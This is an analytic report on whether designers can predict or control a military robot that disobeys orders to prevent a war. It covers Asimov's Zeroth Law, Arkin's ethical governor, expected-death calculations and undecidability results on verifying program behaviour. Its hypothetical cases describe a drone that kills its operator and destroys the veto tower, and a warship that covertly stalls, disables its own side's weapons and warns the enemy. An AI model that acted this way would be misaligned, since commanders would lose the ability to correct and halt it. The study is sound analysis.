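# Can designers predict or control a military robot that disobeys orders to prevent a war?

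## The question and the cases it is asked about

The question is whether the designers of a military robot that could disobey orders on ethical grounds could predict what it would do, and whether they or its commanders could stop it. Such a robot would carry or direct weapons, reason about whether an order is ethical, and disobey if it concluded that the order was wrong. In the strongest version of the idea, it disobeys to prevent a war. As of December 2026, nobody has documented a fielded robot that behaved this way, so the debate relies on hypothetical cases and on what people know about real weapons and software.

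Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, define a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts, so a warship can be one. They also set aside free will and personhood, and we can do the same for this question. Words like "judge" and "refuse" are shorthand for what a program computes and what the machine then does.

### Autonomous weapons in 2026

This report follows the US Department of Defense (since September 2025 also the Department of War) in defining an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. The department's 2023 policy, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that a supervising operator can halt, as long as they need no further input to fire. The definition depends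 on the human's role, not on technical sophistication, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out, so a fairly simple machine can qualify. Lin and colleagues gave the example of the US Navy's Phalanx, a last-ditch defence that fires at incoming missiles without a human approving the shot. States have no agreed international definition. United Nations talks on such weapons ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

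None of this autonomy involves ethics, and a Phalanx cannot object to anything. The weapons of 2026 mostly have narrow autonomy. *Defining Autonomy* (Bondar and Mande, mid-2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that target recognition and help with navigation are routine in Ukraine. It found that no one had yet fielded a drone that takes a goal and does everything else itself, though Russia's V2U came closest. The same paper later describes Russia as already fielding "fully autonomous systems", so the line between narrow and full autonomy is not sharp. The Pentagon wants more autonomy and plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Separately, language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text,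 can reason about ethics in words and, given tools, act. A robot that disobeyed for ethical reasons would need both the weapon and the reasoning. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, a company that makes language models, were already in dispute over autonomous weapons.

### The robot outside the house

In their 2008 report for the US Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney describe a case under the heading "Refusing an order". A commander orders a robot to attack a house known to harbour insurgents. The robot's sensors detect through the walls that many children are inside. The robot is programmed to minimise civilian casualties under the rules of engagement, a military's own orders on when and how its forces may use force, and it refuses to attack.

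Lin and colleagues ask whether the robot or the officer should prevail when the robot refuses an order. The robot may have the better view of the situation, but as far as the officer knows, her order is legitimate. Lin and colleagues also ask who would be responsible for what happens after a refusal, and they worry that letting robots refuse orders may widen the circumstances in which human soldiers refuse them. They do not answer these questions.

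This case involves less disobedience than it seems to, because the same military issued both the order to attack and the instruction to spare civilians. The robot ranks the instruction above the order and follows it. It needs no moral theory of its own to do this, and Lin and colleagues did not want to give it one. They ask only for a robot that breaks the laws of war and the rules of engagement less often than human soldiers do, and say they are not aiming for a perfectly ethical one.

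It is still an override, meaning any act by which a machine puts its own judgement in place of a commander's order. (The Pentagon uses the word for the opposite case, in which an operator halts a weapon.) An override can be a refusal, in which the machine declines to carry out an order and does nothing more than say so, or an intervention, in which it acts to stop others, for example by disabling weapons or revealing a plan. The robot outside the house only refuses. If it had jammed the radios of the infantry platoon behind it so that nobody else could attack the house, that would have been an intervention.

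### Asimov's Zeroth Law

Science-fiction writers considered robot intervention long before the Navy's consultants did. From 1940, Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots three laws, which Clarke (1993) examines in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* as though they were an engineering proposal. The First Law says that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the other two.

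So Asimov's robots can disobey orders from the time they are built. A robot that was only banned from injuring people would refuse to shoot, but the clause about inaction also obliges it to step in when someone else is about to shoot. In one early story, officials obtain robots without that clause because the ordinary ones keep "rescuing" workers from short and fairly harmless exposure to radiation. Clarke notes that removing the clause creates a loophole. One of these robots could drop a heavy weight towards a person, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then be free to let it fall.

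In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov added a Zeroth Law that overrides his earlier three. It forbids a robot to harm humanity as a whole, or to stand by while humanity comes to harm. A robot may therefore injure a person or disobey any order if it concludes that humanity would otherwise suffer. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* traces the idea of such a law back to Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict".

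In the novel, the robots reason their way to this law without any human writing it. They notice that roboticists can change what the laws require by changing the definitions in a robot's programming, and one robot wonders aloud whether robots might modify the laws too. The idea conflicts so badly with its programming that it cannot finish the sentence. Later, facing an urgent threat to the human species, a robot concludes that humanity matters more than any single human being, and that a law greater than the First must exist.

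Asimov's novel gives a fictional example of designers who wrote a few short rules, understood each one, and did not foresee their consequences. It is not evidence that real software would reason like this. In another of his stories, the US Department of Defense suppresses a project to build the perfect robot soldier because it believes that a machine with enough discretion to fight well would not put up with its commanders' foolish decisions.

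### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story of a military AI turning on its own side describes something that never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described a simulation in which a drone learned to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites while a human operator approved or vetoed each strike. Forever Wars' *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws* quotes him as saying that the drone "got its points by killing that threat". In his story, each veto kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. After its trainers taught it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the vetoes.

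Many people, including reporters, took this for a report of a real test, as Undark's *The Military’s Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* recounts. The Air Force denied that any such simulation had taken place. Its spokesperson told Full Fact that the story was "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023). Hamilton conceded that he "mis-spoke" and that the thought experiment came from outside the military, but he still called it a "plausible outcome".

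The story is worthless as evidence about machines, because nobody has produced a run of any program behind it and Full Fact could not find out where the thought experiment came from. People also cite it for the wrong fear. Hamilton's drone has no scruples and fires against orders, whereas the robot outside the house refuses an order to fire. Still, both programs rank something above a human order, which is why the retraction did not satisfy everyone. Forever Wars argued that a policy of keeping a human in charge of each strike means little if the machine can remove the human, and this is true whether the machine acts for a score or a principle.

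### The patrol ship

Unlike these military cases, the patrol-ship case concerns a war that has not yet begun. It is a hypothetical example, and nothing like it is on record.

A robotic warship patrols a strait that two states both claim. The states are at peace, but relations are bad. A foreign naval vessel approaches, and the commander ashore orders the robotic ship to fire first. The ship's program uses its sensor data, its orders, and a language model's broad knowledge of law and history to conclude that firing would start a war and that starting this war would be wrong.

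Suppose first that the ship simply refuses to fire and tells the commander so. The commander can still order another ship to shoot.

Or suppose the robot asks the commander to confirm the order, sends its own assessment to the headquarters above the commander, and waits. Meanwhile, the foreign vessel sails out of range.

In a much more extreme case, the ship disables its own side's weapons, including those of the crewed ships on its network, and radios a warning to the foreign vessel.

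Disabling and warning is plainly an intervention. The delay is harder to classify. A careful human officer might well ask for confirmation of an order like this, and a sensible commander would welcome the question. But a ship that prolongs the query until the target has gone has refused without saying so, and one that appeals to its commander's superiors to get the attack cancelled is acting to stop others, which makes it a mild intervener. The radio traffic could look the same in all of these cases. They differ in the reason for the wait, which an observer may have no good way to determine.

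### Why a war is harder to judge than a house

Lawyers and philosophers distinguish two bodies of rules about war. Laws on conduct in war, or *jus in bello*, cover how fighters may use force once fighting has begun, including whom they may target and how much harm to civilians they may accept. Laws on starting wars, or *jus ad bellum*, cover when a state may use force in the first place. *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009) describes these as the conditions under which a state may morally engage in warfare. The robot outside the house needs a judgement only about conduct, while the patrol ship needs one about starting a war.

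Even rules of conduct are not easy to put into code. Lin and colleagues ask whether an instruction to minimise civilian casualties forbids only attacks that would kill more civilians than combatants, or also attacks that would kill half as many civilians as combatants. They also ask whether a robot may kill one high-ranking combatant if five civilians would die too. They found no precise numbers for such trade-offs. Still, once somebody supplies a number, the robot can compare it with what its sensors detect behind the wall. The facts it needs are close by, and it may see them better than its commander does.

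Most of the information the patrol ship needs is elsewhere. It would have to know whether the foreign vessel is about to attack, because then firing might count as self-defence. It would also have to know what its own government has learned or decided without telling it, and how a foreign cabinet would respond to the loss of a ship. In this case, people in the capital probably have better information than the ship does. The ship also has to compare the likely results of firing and holding fire, since holding fire can lead to war too.

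A little arithmetic shows how delicate that comparison is. Let *p* be the probability of war if the ship fires and *q* the probability of war if it does not. Let *W* be the number of deaths in the war, and *C* the deaths that holding fire would cause in other ways, say because the foreign vessel goes on to sink a crewed ship. Counting only deaths, the ship should hold its fire when

(*p* − *q*) × *W* > *C*.

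If a war would kill 100,000 people and the ship has 200 people aboard, the ship should hold fire whenever *p* exceeds *q* by more than 0.002. If it estimates *p* at 0.30 and *q* at 0.25, it should clearly hold fire, but if it estimates *q* at 0.31 instead, it should shoot. Nobody can estimate the chance of a war precisely enough to rule out a six-point error like this. Someone who thinks striking first is always wrong will reject the formula, but they must still decide whether this shot would be aggression or defence, which depends on many of the same unknown facts.

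One of Asimov's characters objects that the First Law deals with particular people and certainties, while the Zeroth Law deals with "vague groups and probabilities". Clarke thinks this contrast is overdrawn, because harm to one person is also a matter of probability, but agrees that estimates about large groups are far more difficult. The arithmetic shows that good eyesight and a clear rule, which are enough in the house case, are not enough in the war case. It gives no reason to think that a machine would judge worse than a person, since a human commander faces the same difficulty.

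### Two kinds of prediction and two kinds of control

"Can designers predict it?" can be a question about a single act, such as whether a particular ship will fire when ordered to, or about a kind of act, such as whether ships of this design will sometimes refuse and whether they will ever do more than refuse. The designers of the robot outside the house could answer the question about kinds. They wrote the rule, so they would expect refusals wherever the sensors found enough civilians, even though they could not say which houses those would be. Asimov's roboticists could not have answered it, because the Zeroth Law produced a kind of act that nobody had planned for. The question about kinds may well matter more to a navy, because a commander can plan around ships that sometimes refuse to fire, for instance by sending two, but would find it much harder to plan around a ship that might warn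 the enemy.

Control can be divided similarly. Designers can shape a robot beforehand through its rules, its training and what they connect it to. For example, a ship with no link to other ships' weapons cannot disable them over the network. Someone can also stop the robot while it is acting, by giving it a countermanding order, taking over by remote control or cutting its power. Hamilton's imaginary drone defeats this second kind of control, because the operator can veto its actions only while the operator and the tower are both there. How much control remains over the patrol ship depends heavily on the version of the case. If the ship refuses to fire, its commander has lost one shot but can still switch it off or send another ship. If it has already radioed a warning to the foreign vessel, switching it off does not take the warning back.

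## How a machine could come to disobey an order on ethical grounds

How much of a robot's disobedience designers can foresee depends on the kind of program that produces it. Lin and colleagues use a distinction from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* between operationally and functionally moral robots. A robot is operationally moral if its designers worked out the situations it would meet and programmed the right response to each. A functionally moral robot assesses situations itself and determines which rules apply and what to do when they conflict.

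Operational morality suits a robot with a narrow job. Lin and colleagues expect it to fail as robots gain autonomy, because the robots will encounter situations nobody planned for and engineers cannot predict how complex software will respond to new inputs. They propose letting the machine do more of the assessing itself. It may then behave better in an unfamiliar situation, but it will be no easier to predict, because designers cannot list in advance how it will assess situations they did not foresee.

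A robot that refuses orders could run on coded rules, a calculation of consequences, or a language model. Of these, coded rules are closest to operational morality and a language model is furthest from it.

### Coded rules: the ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, produced the best-known rule-based design with a three-year, $300,000 grant from the US Army. He started from the misconduct of human soldiers. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 report from the Army Surgeon General's office in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq said they had mistreated non-combatants. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. Arkin argued that a robot could behave better because it would have no urge to avenge dead friends and no need to shoot first to protect itself.

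Arkin's ethical governor is a software component that sits between a robot's ordinary control program and its weapons. When the control program generates an attack, the governor allows or blocks it. Arkin took the name from the device that keeps a steam engine running at a safe speed.

The governor receives the proposed attack, data from the sensors, and two stores of rules. One store holds prohibitions from the laws of war, which stay the same from mission to mission. The other holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, and these include obligations, for example to engage enemy convoys in a certain area. The governor turns the sensor data into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then permits the attack only if

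(no prohibition applies) and (at least one obligation applies) and (some weapon and aim point keep civilian harm within the limit).

The middle condition, set out in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009), is that a robot should kill only where its mission rules oblige it to. The absence of a prohibition is not enough. The prototype took its limit on civilian harm from a table that graded each target's military importance from 1 to 5, allowing no civilian harm for a grade 1 target and a high level for a grade 5. Arkin's team invented these values for the demonstration.

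In one simulation, the team recreated a 2006 incident in which the US military declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The control program proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, which the robot was prohibited from attacking. In another run, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a place to drop a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings, though it might kill the people in the taxi. The simulations show that the logic works when the statements fed into it are true. Whether a robot could tell a fighter from a mourner in a real war is among the problems Arkin lists as unsolved.

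Operators can reverse the governor's answer in either direction:

| Governor's answer | Operator override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Block | No | The weapon cannot fire |
| Block | Yes | The weapon can fire |
| Permit | No | The weapon can fire |
| Permit | Yes | The weapon cannot fire |

Stopping the robot is much easier than making it fire against its rules. One operator can stop it at once with what *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Arkin as describing as "a big red button". To make it fire against its rules, two people must separately authorise the shot after the system has shown them which rules they would be breaking. A message then goes to military lawyers. Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wiser to leave out this override, so that the robot could err only by not firing.

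Arkin and colleagues also ask whether an autonomous weapon has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, and they answer with "an unequivocal yes". But they mean only that the robot withholds fire and explains why, and if the design includes the two-person procedure, two people can cancel the refusal. Even when a catastrophe is imminent, they let only a human commander or statesman decide to set the robot's rules aside.

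Suppose the patrol ship has a governor, and the foreign vessel is inside the permitted zone with no hospital, landmark or civilian nearby. The governor permits the shot only if somebody has entered the commander's order as an obligation. Otherwise it blocks the shot, which might prevent a war even though the governor has computed nothing about one.

This gap is unsurprising, since Arkin says he is mostly concerned with conduct in war and not with what led people to fight. A designer could fill it by adding a rule against firing when doing so would start a war. But the governor would then have to determine whether firing would start a war, which no sensor can detect.

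The philosopher Peter Asaro objected in an interview, *Military Robots and Just War Theory* (2010), that even the ordinary rules need more interpretation than the logic suggests. Rules of engagement can be vague or inconsistent, he said, and people do not always understand how to apply them. He thought designers who code the rules are coding their own interpretation of them, which may not work in the real world. He still rather liked the governor as a safety device that would warn human operators before they made a mistake.

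Arkin did not know whether the Pentagon would use his design. Its research agency, DARPA, has since returned to the subject with a programme called ASIMOV, which examines how well autonomous weapons will follow ethical standards. According to RealClearBooks' *Inside the Plan to Teach Robots the Laws of War* (2025), DARPA's budget request allotted the programme $5 million for 2024 and $22 million for 2025.

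### Weighing consequences

A program that weighs consequences needs no special rule about wars. It lists its possible actions and the outcomes each could have, multiplies each outcome's estimated probability by its harm, and picks the action with the lowest total. This is a crude form of utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best overall results.

Here are some invented numbers for the patrol ship. If it fires, there is a 30% chance of a war that kills 10,000 people. If it holds fire, there is a 10% chance that the foreign vessel sinks a nearby ship with a crew of 200, and a 5% chance of the same war. The expected deaths, meaning the average over many situations like this one, are:

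Fire: 0.30 × 10,000 = 3,000

Hold fire: (0.10 × 200) + (0.05 × 10,000) = 20 + 500 = 520

The ship therefore refuses to fire. If the estimated chance that firing starts a war were 5.2% and everything else stayed the same, both actions would result in 520 expected deaths. At any lower chance, the ship would obey. For example, it would fire if its software rated the foreign government as too weak to retaliate and estimated the chance of war at 4%.

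The designers of this program understand it completely, and its formula is short. They still cannot predict whether the ship will fire, because its estimate depends on radar data and messages that it will receive only once it is in the strait. Two identical ships could make opposite decisions if they received different data.

The risk to the crew hardly affects the result. Even if holding fire meant certain death for all 200, the threshold would only rise to 7%. Assumptions about the war matter far more. Suppose a war would kill 60,000 people if the foreign navy struck first, because the ship's own side would be unprepared. Holding fire would lead to 3,020 expected deaths, so the ship would fire even though firing still carried a 30% chance of war.

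Lin and colleagues raise several objections to this approach. Nobody can accurately forecast even the short-term results of most actions, and the program may run out of time before it finishes its calculation. Somebody also has to decide whose welfare counts, though the patrol ship's designers can at least settle in advance whether to count foreign sailors. A more basic objection is that adding up harms can justify injustice, such as executing an innocent person to prevent a deadly riot. A ship that only counted deaths would sink an unarmed ferry if it calculated that this would defuse the crisis. Designers could prevent that by putting something like Arkin's governor between the calculation and the weapons, but the governor would not improve the forecast.

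Asaro warned that people can justify all sorts of things when the fate of the world is at stake, even if the danger they want to prevent is extremely unlikely. He was criticising supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile-defence programme of the 1980s, who wanted to automate missile defence and nuclear retaliation because humans would react too slowly. He thought a catastrophic malfunction could be much more likely than the attack the system was meant to stop.

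The same thing can happen in the patrol ship's calculation. Suppose its program assigns a one-in-10,000 chance that firing leads to a nuclear war with 100 million dead. That adds 10,000 expected deaths, more than three times the original total for firing. A one-in-a-million chance would add only 100. Nobody has the experience to tell which probability is right, so the result may depend on the least reliable number in the calculation.

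### A language model trained on written principles

A language model, by contrast, contains billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how likely it is to produce each possible next word in a text. In the first stage of training, a procedure adjusts the weights until the model predicts human writing well. The model learns much about the laws of war, past crises and officers who refused orders, because people have written about them.

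Developers then train the model on examples of good behaviour. People write sample answers or choose the better of two, and further training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Written principles let developers produce many more examples without a person judging each one. In "constitutional AI", a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developers train on the rewritten version. Later, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and the developers use its choices for further training.

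Training on the principle changes the model's weights, as does the rest of its training, so nobody can open the model and find the principle stored as a rule, as they could with one of the governor's prohibitions. Developers can also include the principles in the text that the model reads before each task, but how the model applies them still depends on the weights.

On the patrol ship, other software would describe the radar picture in words and give the model that description, the order and the rules of engagement. The model would then generate text, perhaps some reasoning followed by a decision. It might calculate the expected deaths, cite the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, or point out that the rules of engagement do not authorise a first shot.

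Models could refuse the same order for different reasons and then behave differently later. A model that refused because of the rules of engagement would presumably fire once someone changed them, while one that refused because of the UN Charter might not. Reading a model's stated reasons is of limited help in telling these cases apart, because the computation that produced the text may not follow the steps the text describes.

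Arkin and colleagues kept this sort of learning out of the governor. The only adaptive part of their ethical design changes explicit rules between missions, and the system notifies the operator of the changes. They cite the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who pointed out that people can always check and correct a machine's rules if the machine stores them as symbols. Designers lose that advantage when a robot runs on a language model.

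Asaro objected in 2010 that robots could not do the interpretation needed to apply rules to real situations. That objection is now much weaker because language models can read a vague rule in context and argue for an interpretation. This makes robots that use them more flexible, but a well-argued interpretation can still be wrong.

Lin and colleagues also underestimated machine learning. They discussed Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion of building a program like a child's mind and educating it, but thought the techniques of 2008 were too weak to teach a machine morality. They were closer to right in thinking that learning systems work best with one clear goal, and are less likely to make a clear choice when they have several goals or confusing information. The patrol ship has both problems, since it should obey its commander, follow the law and avoid needless deaths, and it cannot be sure what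 the foreign vessel is doing.

A machine's disobedience is also easier to predict when it has few possible outputs. The governor can only permit or block a shot, so its designers know that its disobedience will mean holding fire. A language model can produce any text, and if the developers connect it to tools, some of that text triggers actions. It could refuse, stall, appeal to headquarters or send a radio message, and its designers have no complete list of the ways it might disobey.

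### From refusing an order to preventing a war

A refusal prevents little if the commander can simply ask someone else. Suppose that after the patrol ship refuses, the commander turns to the crewed ship nearby, which has a 90% chance of firing. With the earlier numbers, the expected deaths after the refusal are

(0.90 × 3,000) + (0.10 × 520) = 2,752.

The robot's refusal has saved only 248 expected deaths compared with firing. Now give it another option, which is to disable the crewed ship's weapons over the network. This leaves that ship more exposed, so suppose the chance of losing its 200 crew rises to 40% and the chance of war from holding fire rises to 10%. Disabling the weapons then costs

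(0.40 × 200) + (0.10 × 10,000) = 1,080.

A program that picks the lowest total will disable the weapons on its own side's ship. The same calculation that made it refuse the order also makes it intervene, although its designers wrote nothing about mutiny. If they had left disabling the weapons off the program's list of options, it would only have refused.

A robot would have to predict more to prevent a war than to refuse an order. It would have to estimate what its commander will do next and how both sides will interpret its interference. If it warned the foreign navy of an attack, the navy might think the warning was a trick. The navy might also believe the warning and shoot first, and the robot would then have caused a war by interfering.

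The robot would also need the goal of preventing wars. A ship that only has to avoid starting a war can comply by holding its own fire, but the goal of preventing wars also gives it a reason to stop everyone else from firing. Asimov's robots had a similar obligation because the First Law also forbade them to let humans come to harm through inaction. Arkin proposed something closer to this than his governor when he suggested that robots serving alongside soldiers could monitor everybody's conduct and report violations, which might discourage soldiers from committing them. Even if it only filed reports, such a robot would already be acting on other people's behaviour as well as its own.

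Lastly, the machine would need the means to act. Designers can leave out the link to other ships' weapons, but the machine would need only a radio to warn a foreign vessel, and a navy can hardly run an uncrewed warship without one.

### Should a military robot object to war?

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2013 that if people build autonomous robots at all, they ought to make them pacifists. Designers choose a robot's values, so they are responsible if those values lead it to kill. War predictably kills many people, and Tonkens did not think that making it somewhat more humane could justify building machines to take part in it. Most of his reasons do not require people to be pacifists themselves. His more modest conclusion would allow automated warfare only if it were the most pacifist option available and people were also working towards peace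 in other ways.

A pacifist patrol ship would be predictable because it would refuse every order to fire on people, without needing to forecast the consequences. It would not necessarily intervene in a conflict, since a rule against killing does not require a robot to stop others from killing.

But refusing to kill can also lead to deaths. The ship would hold fire even if it had established that firing carried no risk of war and that holding fire would result in 520 expected deaths. Just war theory, the tradition behind much of the modern law of war, permits force in defence against an attack. A foreign navy that learned of the ship's pacifism could also safely ignore the ship. Tonkens could reply that this is a reason to leave defence to people, because his stronger conclusion is that states should not pursue automated warfare at all. That is a serious argument about what to build, but it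 doesn't help predict how the armed robots that states do build will behave.

Asaro also opposes autonomous weapons and wants an international ban on them. But his paper *How Just Could a Robot War Be?* concludes that just war theory makes robot soldiers neither completely acceptable nor completely unacceptable, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Peter Mario Asaro*. Engadget's *Philosopher ponders the implications of robot warfare* (2009) reported that he also discussed the benefits of programming robots to disobey certain orders.

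In the 2010 interview, Asaro argued that more ethical robots would not make wars more ethical, because whether a war is just depends on the people who hold military power and how they use it. He also worried that robot armies would let small groups dominate large populations with fewer human collaborators.

The best objection to Asaro's argument comes from his own evidence. He mentions nuclear training simulations in which many people who did not know it was a simulation did not "push the button" when ordered to. If human reluctance can stop a nuclear launch, then the ethics of the people who carry out orders can affect whether a war happens, and robots capable of refusing might have the same effect. Asaro's argument works well against a robot with only Arkin's governor, which never considers whether the war itself is just, but less well against the patrol ship.

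Military robots would get their ethics from the state that deploys them. In an interview quoted in *H+ sat down with robot genius philosopher Peter Asaro* (2009), Asaro called such machines "moral, but not really autonomous", because they do not come up with the morality themselves. Human soldiers have consciences that the government did not give them. A government planning an unjust war could change its robots' rules, or retrain their language models, before ordering the attack.

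## What can and cannot be proved about a program's behaviour

Before accepting a robotic warship, a navy might reasonably ask for a proof that the ship will never refuse an order, or that it might refuse but will never intervene. A theorem from the 1930s implies that no general method can settle such questions for every program. Engineers do prove things about particular programs, although most of these are much simpler than a robot that reasons about war. The theorem does not imply that machines cannot be moral or that nobody can prove a robot safe, as some writers have concluded.

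### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that adds two numbers finishes, while one that counts upwards from zero until it reaches a negative number never does. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish. It is undecidable, which means that no single procedure answers it correctly in every case. Alan Turing proved the essential result in 1936, although the name came later.

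Running the program to see whether it stops gives an answer only if it does stop. A program that is still running after a million steps might stop at the next step or never.

We can prove that no full solution exists by assuming that one does and deriving a contradiction. The proof involves giving programs to other programs as input, which is routine in computing.

1. Suppose somebody has written a program called Checker. Given any program and any input, Checker always finishes and correctly answers "stops" or "runs forever".
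2. Use Checker to write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program as its input. Contrary runs Checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If Checker answers "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Checker answers "runs forever", Contrary stops.
4. Now give Contrary its own text. If Checker answers that Contrary stops, Contrary loops forever. If Checker answers that Contrary runs forever, Contrary stops. Checker is wrong either way.

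If Checker existed, Contrary would take only a few lines to write, so the mistake must be in the first step, and Checker cannot exist. A faster computer would not help, because the proof applies however much speed or memory Checker has.

### Four trolley cases

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) brought this result into the debate about military robots. They altered the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about a runaway vehicle, to remove all the usual excuses for a wrong decision.

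In the first case, a trolley is heading for a group of children and you can divert it towards some men at work, but neither choice is simply right.

In the second case, the trolley is heading safely for an abandoned track, but a notorious villain stands at the switch, ready to send it towards the workers. You are too far away to do anything except shoot her. At that moment she is giving up evil and will let the trolley pass. You ought not to shoot, but whether that is right depends on a choice she is still free to make.

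In the third case, she has no choice. She is already pulling the lever, but the switch has rusted and will not move. You still ought to hold your fire, and this time the physical facts determine this, but you do not know about the rust.

A human would do no better than a robot in any of these. In the fourth case, the villain says she has reformed and builds an automatic controller for the switch, which she delivers in person with its source code. A robot guard must release her if the controller will never send a trolley onto a track closed for repairs, whatever input it receives. Otherwise it must detain her. One choice is clearly right, the code contains all the information needed to make it, and everything is deterministic, but no algorithm can make the right choice for every controller she might have written. Any program for the guard will sometimes release her wrongly, detain her wrongly,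 or analyse the code forever, keeping her in custody even though her controller is safe.

Englert and colleagues then consider the case where the engineer promises that her controller always finishes in a time proportional to the length of its input. They prove in Proposition 10 that this promise does not help the guard, even though it rules out endless loops. They also give a military version, in which army drones land on suspicious cars, inspect the autopilot software and may use deadly force only if the software is malicious. They make no claim about whether a human inspector could do better.

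### A robot that may or may not ever refuse

In these cases the robot judges somebody else's software, but Englert and colleagues point out that their proposition also applies when somebody judges the robot. Their proof needs only small changes to cover a robot that can refuse orders.

Take any program B and any input *y* for it. Build a robot that does the following whenever it receives an order as a message *n* bits long:

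1. Run B on *y* for *n* steps.
2. If B has stopped by then, refuse the order.
3. Otherwise, obey it.

The robot always answers, and with careful programming its answering time is proportional to the length of the message. Suppose B stops after 5,000 steps. The robot then obeys every order shorter than 5,000 bits and refuses every order of 5,000 bits or more. If B runs forever, the robot obeys every order it could possibly receive. In short,

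the robot refuses some order ⇔ B stops on *y*.

Suppose a navy had an inspection procedure that could tell, for any robot, whether it would ever refuse. Anyone could then solve the halting problem for any program by designing the corresponding robot and submitting the design for inspection. Since nobody can solve the halting problem, the inspection procedure cannot exist.

The navy can still predict what this robot will do with any one message by running a copy of its program on that message, but it has no general way to rule out refusals across all possible messages. By contrast, the designers of the robot outside the house could foresee refusals in general but could not predict each one.

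### Rice's theorem

The same proof works for actions other than refusal. If the robot instead radios a warning to the enemy in step 2, the argument rules out a general test for robots that would ever do that. Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general theorem in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. It applies to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some but not all programs have such a property, no procedure can determine for every program whether it has that property.

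The proof works in much the same way. Take "obeys every order" as the property, and let G be a robot that has it. We can build a new robot that first runs B on *y* and, once B stops, behaves exactly like G. The new robot obeys every order if B stops on *y*, and obeys none if B runs forever. Anyone who could tell whether the new robot obeys every order could therefore tell whether B stops on *y*.

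Every robot in Proposition 10 answers promptly, so a navy could not avoid the result by refusing to buy any robot that could hang on its first order.

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a command to use the radio. Inspecting the text can therefore sometimes prove something about the program's behaviour. For example, a program that has no such command, and no way to acquire one, cannot radio a warning.

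*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to alignment, the question of whether an AI system does what people want. It concludes that any non-trivial alignment property of a sufficiently general AI is undecidable. This is right in the sense that no single procedure can decide such a property for all these systems, but the property may still be provable for a particular system.

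### Prohibitions and duties

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an inspector who may rely only on evidence that a computer can check in a finite time. If the rule is "never open the safe", a record of the safe opening proves a violation. But no such system of evidence can prove compliance for every program that complies, because that would solve the halting problem.

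Duties without a deadline are harder to check. Suppose a program must eventually answer every request. A request that has waited a year might still get an answer, and answering one request doesn't guarantee that the program will answer the next. The inspector therefore has no general way to confirm that the program follows the rule or that it breaks it.

The patrol ship that asks for confirmation of its order and then waits could exploit a rule that only requires it to carry out a valid order eventually, because no log of the delay can prove that it has disobeyed. If the rule set a 30-second limit, the log would show whether the ship had obeyed in time.

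### How far the theorems reach

All these theorems concern procedures that must work for every program, so they do not show that any particular robot is unpredictable. For example, we can predict that a robot whose entire program is "obey every order" will never refuse one.

Some programs are still very hard to judge. Pérez-Acle describes one that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe only if it finds one. Whether it ever opens the safe depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted. But nobody has a reason to put such a search in a warship. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstacle comes from programs designed to defeat the inspector, and is not typical. Englert and colleagues accepted that the hard cases might be rare, but pointed out that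 a "typical" program is difficult to define when there are infinitely many programs.

Militaries do have to worry about programs designed to defeat inspectors. Englert and colleagues imagine a defence ministry that buys networked weapons, finds that one foreign company supplied many of the components, and wants to check all the software for sabotage. A competent saboteur would presumably make the code hard to analyse.

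Real robots also have finite memory, whereas the theorems assume unlimited memory. A machine with finite memory has a finite number of states, so in principle an inspector could check whether any of them leads to a refusal. In practice there are far too many states to examine. One kilobyte of memory is 8,192 bits and has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466, while the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms.

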